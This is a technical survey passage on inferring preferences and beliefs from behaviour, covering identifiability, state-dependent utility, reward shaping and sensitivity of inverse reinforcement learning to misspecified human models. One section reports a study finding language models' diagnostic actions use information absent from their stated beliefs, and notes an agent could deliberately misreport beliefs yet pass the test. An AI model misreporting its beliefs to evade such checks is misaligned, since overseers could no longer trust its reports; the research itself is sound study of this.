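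$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\epsilon}{|A|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\big[\omega\, \pi_{\text{next}}(a \mid s) + (1-\omega)\, \pi_{\text{end}}(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{end}}$ is the policy of a player who plans to the end of the game, and $\pi_{\text{next}}$ is the policy of a player who looks one round ahead. Both use the Boltzmann formula and allow for a habit of repeating the last action. The player looks only one round ahead with probability $\omega$, and picks one of the $|A|$ actions at random with probability $\epsilon$.

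Abels and colleagues instructed the models to have particular preferences, such as caring only about the environment. The fitted preferences broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But the joint model, which fitted both the preferences and the way of choosing, predicted new choices better than a model that kept the instructed preferences and fitted only the way of choosing. It also outperformed a model that fitted only the preferences and assumed near-perfect planning.

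Comparing one-off questions with the games separates planning from preference more directly. When the models had no instructions about what to value, they seemed to care about their partner's earnings as much as their own in one-off questions like those economists ask people, but almost entirely about their own in the games. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so short-sightedness does not seem to explain it.

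The experiment also avoided one kind of false belief by telling each model exactly what rule its partner would follow. Abels and colleagues warn that when partners are unknown, wrong expectations could distort the estimated preferences. For instance, a model that wrongly expected its partner to punish selfishness might contribute generously and appear kind.

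## Whether actions can reveal beliefs and preferences separately

A language model that is generous in the shared-fund game may care about its partner, or it may expect to be punished for selfishness. Observing more rounds may not show which, because caring more about an outcome and thinking it more likely can have exactly the same effect on behaviour. Researchers call this a problem of **identifiability**, meaning whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation.

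Tom, who goes left on seven evenings out of ten when his train is on the left, shows the problem in its simplest form. Let $\theta$ be the probability he gives to "left", and let $D$ be how much better it is for him to be on the correct platform than on the wrong one. If he weighs his options by expected value, going left is worth $\theta D - (1-\theta)D$ more to him than going right. Under the Boltzmann formula, his log-odds of going left are therefore:

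$$\log \frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = \beta\,(2\theta - 1)\,D$$

An observer can measure only the product on the right-hand side, which is 0.85. That value is consistent with a careless man who is certain of the platform and with a careful man who is 69 per cent sure of it. It is also consistent with a man who wants to miss the train and thinks it is probably on the right, because reversing the signs of both $D$ and $2\theta - 1$ leaves the product unchanged. Watching for a thousand more evenings would let the observer estimate the product more precisely but not separate its factors.

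### Changing the stakes

The observer could wait for evenings when more depends on the train. The table shows how often each version of Tom would go left.

| | Usual stakes | Every train matters twice as much | Only a right-hand train matters twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of "left" but careless | 70% | 84.5% | 70% |
| 69% sure, weighs expected values | 70% | 84.5% | 54% |
| 75% sure, follows the averaged-state likelihood | 70% | 74.4% | 68% |

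Doubling all the stakes doubles the log-odds in the first two rows, so the odds go from 7:3 to 49:9. This does not help distinguish carelessness from a mistaken belief, but it does distinguish the two decision rules, because a man who acts on a single guess still guesses "right" a quarter of the time, however much he wants to get home.

Unequal stakes are more useful. A man who is certain that the train is on the left ignores what he would lose if it were on the right, whereas an uncertain man considers that loss and goes left less often. But the observer has to know how the stakes changed and which decision rule Tom follows. Under the averaged-state likelihood, the uncertain Tom would go left 68 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 70 per cent.

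If the observer doesn't know the rewards, the problem returns. Let $D_L$ be what Tom gains by choosing correctly when the train is on the left, and $D_R$ the same for the right. His log-odds are then:

$$\beta\,\big[\theta\, D_L - (1-\theta)\, D_R\big]$$

Each probability appears only multiplied by a stake. Suppose another man thinks the two platforms equally likely, but a left-hand train matters 1.39 times as much to him as either train does to Tom, perhaps because it is the express, and a right-hand train matters 0.61 times as much. He will go left exactly as often as the Tom who is 69 per cent sure. If a right-hand train then matters twice as much to each man as before, both will go left 54 per cent of the time.

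### Bets that mislead

Philosophers and economists ran into this problem when they tried to measure belief. Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and the statistician Leonard Savage, in 1954, proposed inferring what people believe from how they would bet. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among bets satisfy certain postulates, the person chooses as if they assigned a definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility.

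Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains that Savage's method finds the right probabilities only if a given prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. When the prize's value depends on the state of the world, decision theorists call this **state-dependent utility**. The standard example comes from a letter to Savage by the economist Robert Aumann, in which Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith is a surgeon and his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. To find out, a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

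Baccelli considers four ways in which the loss of his wife might change Mr Smith. He might become more **cautious**, so that a prize of $x$ would be worth only $\sqrt{x}$ to him. Suppose he thinks her death 50 per cent likely. For a prize of 100, he would rather bet on an event that has a 10 per cent probability and can happen only if she lives, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. For a prize of 9, he would rather bet on her death. These choices are inconsistent, so the decision theorist can at least see that something is wrong. The same is true if he would become an **ascetic** who preferred less money, since he would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

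In the other two cases there is no warning, because Mr Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates. If he would be devastated, money would mean nothing to him after her death, so he would never bet on it, just like a man who thought her death impossible. If he would be downhearted and enjoy money half as much, he would bet as if recovery were twice as likely as death, although he thinks them equally likely.

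The general reason takes two lines of algebra. Choose any positive number $a(s)$ for each state, and change the person's beliefs and utilities together:

$$b'(s) = \frac{a(s)\, b(s)}{\sum_t a(t)\, b(t)}, \qquad u'(s,x) = \frac{u(s,x)}{a(s)}$$

The expected utility of every option changes by the same factor, so the person makes the same choices. (In the Boltzmann formula, a change in $\beta$ cancels the factor.) Baccelli concludes that all we can safely infer about belief from the bets is that someone who cares which prize they would get in some event must give that event a probability above zero. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, adds that infinitely many more descriptions fit the same preferences if their terms can also vary with the act.

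Savage could infer beliefs from bets by assuming that prizes have the same value in every state. Inverse reinforcement learning usually can't make that assumption, because its rewards vary with the state. Without it, a person's choice of bet could reflect either how likely they think a state is or how much they value the prize in that state.

One way to separate beliefs from preferences is to ask about imaginary bets. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) supplemented a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under hypothetical probabilities. The decision theorist could ask Mr Smith how he would bet if recovery and death were equally likely. If he is downhearted, he will describe the same bets he makes now, which suggests that he already thinks the two equally likely.

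*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) found that this first system does not guarantee a unique answer, because it relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities. It also found that a related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives a version in which the person also ranks lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as "she recovers and you have 10 pounds". Nobody can give Mr Smith that choice. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to go beyond choices in this way, so the decision theorist relies on what Mr Smith says.

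### Different wants, identical choices

Even an observer who knows a person's beliefs cannot recover the whole reward function. As Rawat and Rust explain, choice probabilities reveal only the differences between action values in the same state. They credit several teams with showing that many reward functions produce the same differences. Take any function $h(s)$ and define a new reward:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, h(s') - h(s)$$

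The person expects to gain $h$ on entering a state and to lose it on leaving. Along any sequence of states, these additions cancel, except for the $-h$ of the starting state. That amount is the same for every plan, so the best plan does not change. Computer scientists call this **reward shaping**.

Suppose an observer thinks that a commuter gains 4 from any action that takes her to the station and loses 4 from whatever she does next. Ignoring discounting, the gain and loss cancel, so this observer predicts the same journeys as one who leaves both out. Then the council reroutes the number 7 bus from the station to the beach. The first observer still credits her with 4 for boarding it but no longer subtracts 4 for her next action, and so expects her to board it too often. The two reward functions therefore predict different journeys after the change, although they fitted the earlier journeys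 equally well.

Both observers still agree on what people will do if only the fare changes, because they subtract it from the rewards of the same actions. Economists narrow the possible explanations by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for instance, Lee and colleagues assumed that giving up the story earned a reader nothing. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, predictions for new conditions may be wrong too.

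False beliefs about the rules add another exact match. Suppose a person expects the probabilities $\hat{p}$ when the true ones are $p$, and let $V$ be the values they calculate from $\hat{p}$. Now imagine someone who knows the true rules and has this reward function:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\big]\, V(s')$$

Adding the true expectation of $V$ to $\tilde{r}$ gives the first person's action values, so the two people behave identically. So for anyone with mistaken beliefs about the rules, there could be a well-informed person with different preferences who acts the same way. The drivers who avoided the ring road were one example.

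### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Most of these rival explanations seem far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the usual scientific practice of preferring simpler explanations will not rule them out.

One model divides a person into a reward function $R$ and a **planner** $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all sources of error, including false beliefs and forgetfulness. The observer already knows the person's whole policy $\pi$ and looks for pairs $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. Without further assumptions, every reward function qualifies, because there is always a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward. For any policy a helper chooses without further information, there is some reward function under which it loses at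 least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then consider three absurd explanations:

| Planner | Reward function | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Does $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | The person wants to do exactly what they do |
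| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for any other | The person hates everything they do |

Running the planner on the reward function produces $\pi$, so any explanation that fits must contain the information in $\pi$ and cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of $\pi$. But adding a few lines of code to that description is enough to write each of the three absurd explanations. They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity does not exclude them.

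A similar argument applies to an explanation that most people would accept. If the signs of its rewards are reversed and the planner is changed to pursue the opposite of any reward it is given, the new planner and rewards produce the same behaviour and need only a few more symbols to describe. They describe a person who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and always chooses the wrong actions for getting it, like the Tom who is trying to miss his train. An assistant that accepted this explanation would work as hard as it could against what the person really wants.

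The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which steps such as reversing a sign or picking the largest number take little code. This seems fair, since designing a language around the right answer would require already knowing the answer.

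They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation of a real person's behaviour is much longer than the absurd ones. They think so because a full account of human bias would need much numerical detail, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and nobody has found a simple method despite long effort. If they are right, a preference for simpler explanations will favour the absurd ones, and if not, it will leave sensible and absurd explanations tied.

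The result concerns an observer who has only behaviour and a preference for short explanations. It does not show that people's wants are unknowable, and Armstrong and Mindermann say it is "no reason for despair". They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these **normative assumptions** and think a few might be enough.

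The belief-based model makes one such assumption, that people plan well given their beliefs. This rules out the explanation that a person acts without wanting anything, but still allows the explanation that they want to do exactly what they do.

### Known rewards and repeated tasks

The study of tennis serves by Anderson et al. avoids the problem of separating beliefs from preferences by treating the reward as known and restricting the form of the servers' beliefs. If some servers were also saving their strength for later games, this would appear in the results as a mistaken belief about serving.

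Even when the rewards are known, a person's actions in a single task may not be enough to identify their beliefs. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy and colleagues inferred players' beliefs about a game's physics, and had to rule out the possibility that a player believes every action leads straight to the goal. Such a player would have no reason to prefer one action to another, so a flexible enough model could use this belief to explain anything they did. Using several tasks with different goals rules out this explanation, because the same action can't lead straight to a different place each time the goal changes. This assumes that people keep the same beliefs from one task to the next.

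In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner from data. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Someone who assumed the student overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

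Their **learned planner** is a neural network that takes in a map and a reward function and produces a policy. In one version, they trained it on tasks with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for rewards that made it reproduce a person's behaviour on new tasks. In the other, they had no known rewards, so they fitted the planner and the rewards together while pulling the network towards optimal planning. Both versions assume that people plan in the same way on similar tasks. The second also assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the explanation that a person has the opposite rewards and acts to minimise them.

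Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the gain, even when some rewards were known. A better network might reduce those errors, but the method would still need the same assumptions about people.

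An observer can also presume that people's beliefs are close to the truth, as Dennett did, and give this up only when the evidence against it is strong. Rational expectations is the extreme case, in which no evidence is strong enough. With a weaker presumption, the observer can recognise an unusual mistake if there is plenty of data. But when a false belief and a strange preference fit the actions equally well, the observer has only the presumption to choose between them, and will attribute people's real mistakes to odd tastes.

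### How far past choices limit future ones

Observers can also watch the same person in different environments. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that watching someone in two environments can reveal their rewards up to a constant, if the environments' rules differ enough. This works only if the person knows both sets of rules. A commuter who has not heard that the number 7 bus now goes to the beach will board it as before, and an observer who assumes she knows about the change will infer that she likes the beach.

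Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how far an observer can use an agent's past choices to predict what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own model of causes and effects, and that the observer can measure this utility. They also assume that the agent is **grounded**, meaning that it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watched it.

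In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at a healthy level. At least two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

| | Success with ordinary patients | Success once blood pressure is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First set of beliefs | A 40%, B 60% | A 20%, B 80% |
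| Second set of beliefs | A 40%, B 60% | A 80%, B 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would give the new patients B, and one with the second set would give them A. Both are right about ordinary patients, so no amount of data on ordinary patients can show which set of beliefs an AI has.

For the new patients, the AI's expected success rate with B minus its rate with A could have been anything from −1 to 1, but its past behaviour still narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range were above zero, the observer could be sure the AI would not choose A. This can happen when the new situation resembles most of the old ones. Suppose 90 per cent of the original patients already had the healthy blood pressure, and B worked for 80 per cent of these and A for 30 per cent. Even if A would now work for everyone in the remaining tenth and B for none, B would succeed for 72 per cent of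 all patients and A for 37 per cent.

Weaker assumptions give wider ranges. If the AI's beliefs about ordinary patients can be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure), the range in the original example grows to between −0.55 and 0.88. If the AI learns that something about the patients has changed but not what, the observer cannot exclude any choice. The observer also cannot exclude any choice if the AI has a goal of its own whose connection with the measured utility is unknown, even if the AI's beliefs are accurate. Predicting behaviour in new settings therefore involves the same difficulty as inferring what an agent wants.

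### Comparing what an agent says with what it does

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believe, but this assumes that they know their beliefs and will report them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) introduces a method for testing this assumption without knowing what the agent wants, and applies it to language models.

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and puts the risk of heart disease at 30 per cent. In a separate conversation, it reads the same notes and decides whether to diagnose the disease. Now take all the patients for whom it said 30 per cent. If the stated risk contains everything the model knows about the disease, those it diagnosed should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. If 40 per cent of the diagnosed patients are ill and only 20 per cent of the rest, the model used information that was missing from its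 answer. In symbols, where $q$ is the stated belief and $s$ the true state, the requirement is:

$$P(a \mid q, s) = P(a \mid q)$$

The averaged-state likelihood also assumes that the true state affects an action only through the belief. The test does not require the belief to be accurate. Even if half of the patients are actually ill, the two groups should have the same rate.

A second requirement is that the stated belief should affect the model's choices. As the stated risk rises, the model should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The researchers don't need to know these values, because they search for any set that would make the shifts consistent. Yamin and colleagues proved that if both requirements hold, the model's behaviour matches that of some nearly rational agent who really holds the stated beliefs. "Nearly rational" here covers a wide range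 of agents, including Boltzmann-rational ones.

Yamin and colleagues tested four models (two versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) on four diagnostic tasks covering heart disease, diabetes, crying in children and fever in children. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted the true state from the risk the model stated, then added the model's action to see how much the prediction improved. Adding the action reduced the error by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 to 6 per cent for the others, though for two of those three the average was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. On the second test, nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and Llama failed on fever.

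The test suits language models because researchers can ask for the belief and the action in separate conversations, so neither answer affects the other. Asking a person about their beliefs may change what they do, as with Maya and the second door. Passing the test would not prove that an agent is sincere, because Yamin and colleagues say a sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

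A model could pass both tests with a rule as simple as always stating half the risk that it acted on. Each stated number would still correspond to one real belief, and a higher number would still mean a higher risk. The test allows any utilities, and some set of utilities will reconcile the understated risks with the model's choices, just as Mr Smith's bets fitted more than one belief. Comparing the stated risks with the number of patients who turn out to be ill would show that the stated risks are too low, but not whether the model was hiding what it believed, because a model that sincerely underestimated the risk by half would give the same answers.

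## How a wrong model of the person distorts the values learned

Even with a correct model of how a person chooses, several reward functions may remain possible. If the model is only roughly correct, an observer may also reject the true reward function in favour of a false one that predicts the person's behaviour as well or better.

Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who concludes that this person enjoys boring work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. An observer who knows about the goal could predict all 100, but only by understanding how each task leads to it, and a few mistakes would bring their score below 99. If we choose between the observers by accuracy, we may choose the one who is wrong about what the person wants.

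Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone who has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last possible day. After six days, a model that assumed optimal choice with random errors assigned a very high probability to the writer not caring about the paper. When the writer finally did the work, the model attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the writer not caring.

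The right explanation of a person's behaviour may not turn out to predict that behaviour best, even though it also predicts details such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect that it eventually would, but they point out that linguists had similar hopes for grammar. Models that used the tree structure of sentences predicted the next word worse than models that treated a sentence as a chain of words.

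More data of the same kind may not help. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives the example of a model of drink purchases that leaves out the weather. People buy cold drinks on hot days, so the model may attribute their choices to something that correlates with heat, or estimate the drinks' values as closer together so that noise can explain the variation. Steinhardt suggests judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones where somebody has intervened. One such intervention was telling Tom the platform.

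### Errors that do no harm

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a precise definition of tolerating an error. Let $f$ be the observer's model of how rewards lead to a policy, and let $g$ be the way the person really chooses. If the person's rewards are $R^*$, then with unlimited data the observer sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward function $R$ that explains it:

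$$f(R) = g(R^*)$$

The model is **robust** to the error if every such $R$ is equivalent to $R^*$. Two reward functions might count as equivalent if they make the same policies optimal, or only if they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose someone likes tea best, then water, then coffee. They buy tea most often, but out of habit they buy coffee more often than water. An observer who infers their preferences from how often they buy each drink will correctly bring them tea, but will bring coffee rather than water if the tea runs out.

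| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policy matters | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is the most common one in every state | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | Some, including a wrong weight on entropy | A wrong weight on entropy |

The middle row shows that the true-state model can still rank the options correctly when some people hold false beliefs. Suppose that 40 per cent of the town's drivers have not heard that the roadworks on the ring road are over. If 73 per cent of the informed drivers and 27 per cent of the others take the ring road, it gets 55 per cent of the traffic. An observer who assumes that everyone knows the facts will correctly conclude that the ring road is better, but will estimate its advantage at 0.18 units instead of 1. Once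 more than half of the drivers are misinformed, the observer will conclude that the wrong road is better.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong rules for how actions change the state. But this analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so a slight difference counts as a complete failure. According to the paper, a small error in the discount factor or the rules would presumably lead to a similar reward function, but the analysis leaves this question open.

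### When small errors have large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define a distance between reward functions. They first remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies: reward shaping, overall scale, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes. The distance between what remains is 0 if the two functions rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart, so a guarantee that the learned reward function is within 0.5 of the true one is worth very little.

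Under the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, they found, an observer's error is tolerable only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with slightly different rewards. A wrong $\beta$ passes this test, because it has the same effect as rescaling the rewards. For two other errors they proved strong negative results:

- If the observer's discount factor differs from the person's, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, however close the two factors are. The only condition is that actions make a difference somewhere in the environment.
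- If the observer's transition probabilities differ from the person's, the same holds, even if they differ for only one action in one state.

Both results apply to the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, and to most others that anyone is likely to use.

The result about transition probabilities bears directly on true-state observers, who assume that people know the real rules. Suppose Leila is deciding whether to have an operation. Success is worth 41 to her, failure −159 and leaving things alone 0. She believes that the operation succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but the real figure is 79 per cent. The value of the operation is:

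$$0.80 \times 41 - 0.20 \times 159 = 1 \quad \text{(by her belief)}$$

$$0.79 \times 41 - 0.21 \times 159 = -1 \quad \text{(in fact)}$$

With $\beta$ at 1, someone in Leila's position would choose the operation 73 per cent of the time. An observer who saw many such choices and assumed she knew the real figure would infer that the operation was worth 1 to her. An assistant that relied on this inference would recommend the operation and so repeat her mistake. The inferred rewards rank her two options in the wrong order, so their distance from her true rewards is 1, the maximum.

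The error in the operation's value is the error in the probability times the difference between the outcomes, or 0.01 × 200 = 2. However small the error in the probability, some pair of outcomes is far enough apart to reverse the decision, and the proof allows for every possible pair. A small error in the discount factor can also reverse a decision. A loan that provides 181 now and requires repaying 200 one step later is worth 1 to someone with a discount factor of 0.90, but −1 if the factor is 0.91.

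Leila loses only 1 unit by having the operation, which is small compared with the 200-unit difference between success and failure. The distance does not reflect how small her loss is, because it compares the loss with the largest difference her choice could have made, which was also 1 unit.

Skalse and Abate also prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards can tolerate every small error in the observed policy. Someone who slightly prefers tea might choose it 51 per cent of the time, while someone who slightly prefers coffee might choose tea 49 per cent of the time, so a tiny error in the data can reverse the inferred preference. Considering only people with large rewards does not solve the problem, because large rewards can cancel out and leave a person nearly indifferent. Skalse and Abate conclude that it may be prohibitively difficult to guarantee accurate inferences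 from real human behaviour.

### When a better model gives better rewards

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it too begins with a case where inference fails. In this example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. Low numbers are better if the reward parameter $\theta$ is near 0, and high numbers are better if it is near 1. The observer sees the person pick 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1.

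The interval can be so narrow that the person's choice probabilities almost match the model's for every value of $\theta$. Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any set of recorded actions, as long as actions vary continuously. They consider such cases unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall on exactly the recorded actions. The record itself would also be improbable, because the person would hardly ever pick a number in so narrow an interval.

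For less contrived cases, they give a limit on the error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true parameters and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. Let $K$ be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's action probabilities and those the model predicts for $\theta^*$. Assume that the log-probability of each action, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c$ everywhere. Then:

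$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, K$$

With plenty of data, the observer chooses $\tilde\theta$, which maximizes the average log-likelihood. Because of the curvature, the average log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ is lower by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2$. But this gap cannot exceed $K$, since no setting of the model fits the person's choices better than the person's own probabilities do.

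Halving $K$ therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The limit is useful only if $c$ is well above zero, which requires different rewards to produce clearly different behaviour. Hong and colleagues also show a small grid where this assumption fails. Going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so seeing someone go up is consistent with two separate ranges of $\theta$.

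They also prove that $K$ is at most proportional to the person's error about the rules or the discount factor, but the constant can be very large. For an error about the rules, it is 75,000 with the settings of their grid experiments (five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98). The experiments are therefore better evidence that small errors do limited harm than the proof is.

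In three of these grids, an observer had to infer how much a distant goal was worth to simulated people who could also stop at a nearer point worth 1. Moves went wrong 30 per cent of the time. Some people underestimated this risk and headed for the goal too readily, while others were short-sighted and stopped too soon. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with $K$. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, where the observer had to infer the landing pad's position from the behaviour of simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning.

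Hong and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As they changed the observer's model in steps from a near-optimal pilot to this imitation, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. But each step was bound to move the model in the right direction, because it added more of the policy that the observer was trying to model. A researcher who adds a guess about what players believe cannot be sure that it will improve the model.

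### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including ones that differ without affecting choices under the observer's model. The likelihood is flat across these functions, so $c$ is zero and Hong and colleagues' limit does not apply. Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, and in their experiments the observer had to find only one number.

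The two teams also measure error differently. Suppose an observer already knows that success is worth 41 to Leila and only has to infer how bad failure would be. If the observer wrongly assumes that she knows the real success rate, the observer will infer that failure is worth −149.5 to her instead of −159. This is a modest error of 6 per cent by Hong and colleagues' measure, and it would shrink along with her mistake about the success rate. By Skalse and Abate's measure, it is the largest error possible because it reverses the decision.

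Designers can reduce the danger by ruling out some reward functions in advance. If an observer knows that Leila's best and worst outcomes are no more than 10 units apart, an error of one percentage point in a probability shifts the operation's value by at most 0.1. But the restriction has to be true, and a limit like this can be too low because people's stakes are sometimes very high.

### Options the person never considered

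An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet beside it will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

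Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing a path across a grid containing lava. Each person took the best path they had considered, but the robot made various wrong assumptions about which paths those were. The table shows the average true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew which paths the person had considered. A negative number means the wrong assumption helped.

| Had the person considered the best path? | The robot's assumed set of paths | Average loss |
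|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. The error therefore does no harm when averaged over both arrangements.

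In the last row, a few very large losses account for most of the average, the largest being 24.7. These happen when the person's choice is the worst path in the robot's assumed set. In one example, a person considers only two bad paths and takes the slightly better one. The robot doesn't know about the other bad path and assumes the person turned down several shorter paths with less lava. It infers that the person likes lava and long walks, when the person actually dislikes both.

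Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest assuming that people considered many options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. But the peanut mistake comes from assuming too many options. A belief-based model could treat the shopper as believing there is only one packet on the shelf, if the observer can tell what the shopper noticed.

### Guarantees for imperfect people

In 2026, Villin and colleagues gave a theoretical guarantee for people who choose nearly optimally. It assumes that in every environment these people act exactly as someone with slightly different rewards would. No amount of data removes the extra error that these people's mistakes cause. The assumption covers a demonstrator who is slightly wrong about the goal or a little more erratic than expected, but not a driver who treats icy roads as dry, because the rewards that would explain how this driver brakes on ice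 would not explain how they brake on a dry road.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, infer reward functions without modelling how people make errors. Their method takes, for each demonstrator, a declared upper limit on how far that demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the best. It keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits, so each new demonstrator can only narrow the set. They proved that this can recover the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it, as long as the limits together rule out the wrong reward functions. They also constructed data on which maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a fixed amount, while their method gets arbitrarily close to the correct answer.

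The result depends on the declared limits. Someone like Leila, who chooses the operation 73 per cent of the time when it is really worth −1, falls short of the best choice by 0.73 on average. Given that limit, and leaving aside how Kim and colleagues scale rewards, the method would keep every value of the operation between −1 and 2.7, and so correctly leave open whether she should have it. Given a limit of 0.5, it would keep only values between −0.68 and 1.86, which exclude the true one. Setting the right limit requires knowing how much Leila loses through her false belief, and this depends on the rewards that the observer is trying to learn.

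### When modelling beliefs helps

For a choice like Leila's, the error in the inferred value is the difference between the outcomes times the gap between the belief the observer assumes and the belief she holds. The true-state observer assumes 79 per cent, one percentage point below her belief of 80 per cent. A belief-based observer who guessed 80.5 per cent would do better, and one who guessed 82 per cent would do worse. Modelling beliefs therefore helps if the observer's guess is closer to what the person believes than the truth is.

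The drivers who have not heard that the roadworks have ended expect the ring road to take 30 minutes, when it takes 20. An observer who guesses that they expect 28 minutes reduces the error in the inferred rewards from 2 units to 0.4. But if the observer is also wrong by two minutes about drivers who know a road well, the guess adds an error of 0.4 units where the true-state model had none. Modelling beliefs is most likely to help when the observer has a specific reason to think people are misinformed, such as a record of what they could not have seen.

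Inferring beliefs and rewards from the same actions is riskier. The extra freedom lets the model fit behaviour more closely, which lowers $K$, but it also lets a change in beliefs offset a change in rewards, which lowers $c$. The limit on the reward error may therefore rise even as the predictions improve. In Reddy and colleagues' simulation of users with scrambled buttons, inferring the beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards, worked much better than inferring both together.

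The observer also needs the right rule for how people act on their beliefs. When Jill prescribed the safe drug, an observer who knew her belief but used the averaged-state likelihood was only 55 per cent confident that she preferred a cure. A true-state observer, who wrongly assumed that Jill knew which drug was the cure, was also 55 per cent confident, so knowing her belief didn't help the observer who used the averaged-state likelihood.

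## Learning from people who judge AI behaviour they cannot fully see

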